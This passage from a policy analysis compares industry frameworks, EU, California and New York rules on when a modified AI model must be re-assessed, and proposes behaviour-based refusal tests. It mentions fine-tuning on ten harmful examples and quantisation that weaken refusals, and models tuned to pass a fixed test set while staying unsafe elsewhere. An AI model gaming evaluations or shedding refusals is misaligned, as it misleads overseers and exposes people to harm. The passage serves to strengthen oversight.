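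A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds. The code's examples include material changes in a model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) or affordances (what it has the means to do). Such changes can come from further training, new tools or more computing time per answer. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before it offers the changed model on the market.

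Of these rules, only this one clearly covers all three kinds of modification, and it includes behaviour as well as capability. Its weakness is that the provider judges whether the justification still holds. OpenAI's version is also narrower in one respect, because it mentions only capabilities, while the code excuses a signatory from the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances are unchanged. A model that had become more likely to help with a cyberattack, but no better at it, could qualify for the exemption under OpenAI's wording but not under the code's.

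A provider can also save work by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process. It must meet these conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause a systemic risk.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
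- It knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase systemic risk.

The benchmark condition works well for capability, where a lower score generally means less danger. On its own, though, it could be met by a model that had mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, because such a model wouldn't necessarily score higher on a test of biology or hacking. The condition on known differences is meant to cover that case, but a provider that hasn't run refusal tests on the changed model might not know about the difference.

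### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

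California's law requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to require a new report, but it doesn't define a substantial modification. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, but the framework contains no separate definition for California. Its closest provisions cover report updates for models subject to the EU AI Act, and optional lighter tests.

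New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it follows California's law closely, including the wording on substantially modified models.

Both laws mainly require disclosure. A developer must follow its own framework and publish what it found, but neither law prescribes a particular test for a modified model. The customer-service company is not a frontier developer under California's definition, because a frontier developer must itself use more than 10²⁶ operations and the company's adapter takes less than a millionth of that.

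### Three modifications under each rule

The table shows how the rules apply to a new adapter trained on refund calls, a new attention mechanism followed by retraining, and a web search tool. The original developer makes the change in every row except the one for an outside company.

| Rule | New adapter | New attention mechanism | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Ordinarily no, if the base is below High | Yes for a new frontier model; for an update, only if capability rises unexpectedly | Yes, if the old reports no longer apply |
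| Anthropic's policy | Probably at the next Risk Report | At release if the model is significantly more capable | Probably at the next Risk Report |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Only if capability rises materially | Only if capability rises materially | Yes, if it adds meaningful new capabilities |
| EU one-third rule, for an outside company | No | No, at the scale of DeepSeek's or NVIDIA's retraining | No |
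| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it undermines the case for accepting the risks | Yes, if it undermines the case for accepting the risks | Yes, if it undermines the case for accepting the risks |
| California and New York | New report if the change is "substantial" | New report if the change is "substantial" | Unclear whether a tool modifies the model |

None of these rules requires the customer-service company to test its own adapter. Other laws might, for instance if the company used the model to screen job applicants, which the EU treats as a high-risk use. Otherwise, the company decides whether to test, subject to its contracts.

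Replacing the attention mechanism is the change most likely to go untested under company policies without good reason. If the modified model only matches the old benchmark scores, as developers usually intend, a trigger based on increased capability won't apply, even though the model has new weights and may have had new safety training.

### The case for compute thresholds

A company can calculate its training compute with one multiplication before it starts, and an official can check the result from the number of weights and tokens. The company doesn't need to hire evaluators or predict how the model will behave. It can also plan its work to stay below the compute threshold, so a small business can be sure it won't unexpectedly take on the duties of a frontier developer.

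Compute is also a reasonable guide to the changes the thresholds are mainly meant to catch. A company that uses a third of a frontier model's original compute can teach it a lot, and has the money to test it properly. Fine-tuning a model to handle refunds can't plausibly give it a new ability to design weapons. If the EU treated every company that trained an adapter as a provider, thousands of small firms would have to produce documents about models they barely understand, and the AI Office would struggle to read them all.

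The Commission's rule also leaves the original provider's duties in place. That provider knows the model best and can test the fine-tuning service it offers to customers, as OpenAI's framework requires. Relying on the original provider works less well for models with public weights, because it may never learn how other companies have modified them.

### The case against

The compute used to modify a model has little to do with how much its behaviour changes. Qi and colleagues weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples. Quantisation can also weaken refusals with little or no training, and adding a web search tool, which requires no training, can make a model much more useful to an attacker.

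Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this. The EU would have to reduce the threshold about 80,000-fold to cover the 100-million-token adapter. The rule would then also cover a huge number of harmless adapters, and it would still miss Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning on ten examples.

Several modifications can also use more than a third of the original compute in total, even if each uses less. For example, one company might train a model with 20% of the original compute and publish the result, and another might do the same to that version, for a total of 40%. If each company considers only its own work, nobody becomes the provider of the final model.

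Compute thresholds are therefore useful for deciding who should have the heavy duties of a frontier developer, but poor for deciding whether a modified model needs a refusal test. A law could use compute to assign those duties and still require every company that serves a modified model to run a short behaviour evaluation.

### Triggers based on measured behaviour

Such a rule could require a company to run the same harmful requests through the model before and after each change, and to do a fuller evaluation if the results differed by more than a set margin. It would apply equally to adapters, new architectures and tools. It would also fit Abraham and Bucknall's proposed rule for urgent changes, because the test could have the same deadline as the log entry.

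The test needn't cost much. With 600 requests and 500-token answers, a company would generate 300,000 tokens for each version, which would cost $3 at $10 per million tokens. It would also pay for a judge model and for someone to read a sample of the answers. The full evaluation that follows an alarm costs more, so the choice of margin matters. If a company tested ten kinds of harm separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm per update, assuming the tests were independent.

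A serious objection is that companies could tune their models to a fixed set of tests, even without meaning to. A model can learn to refuse the same 600 requests without becoming safer on others.

Keeping some requests secret would expose this. Suppose a tuned model gives unsafe answers to 1% of the known requests but 5% of new ones. An outside tester who sent 300 new requests would expect about 15 unsafe answers. The chance of seeing three or fewer, a rate of 1% or less, is about one in 6,000.

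Test requests don't stay secret for long if the tester has to send them to the company's servers, where they appear in the logs. The tester would have to replace them regularly, which makes scores harder to compare. One compromise is to compare versions on a fixed set and also run a fresh set on both the old and new versions, to check whether the new one was tuned to the fixed set. This only works if the old version is still available.
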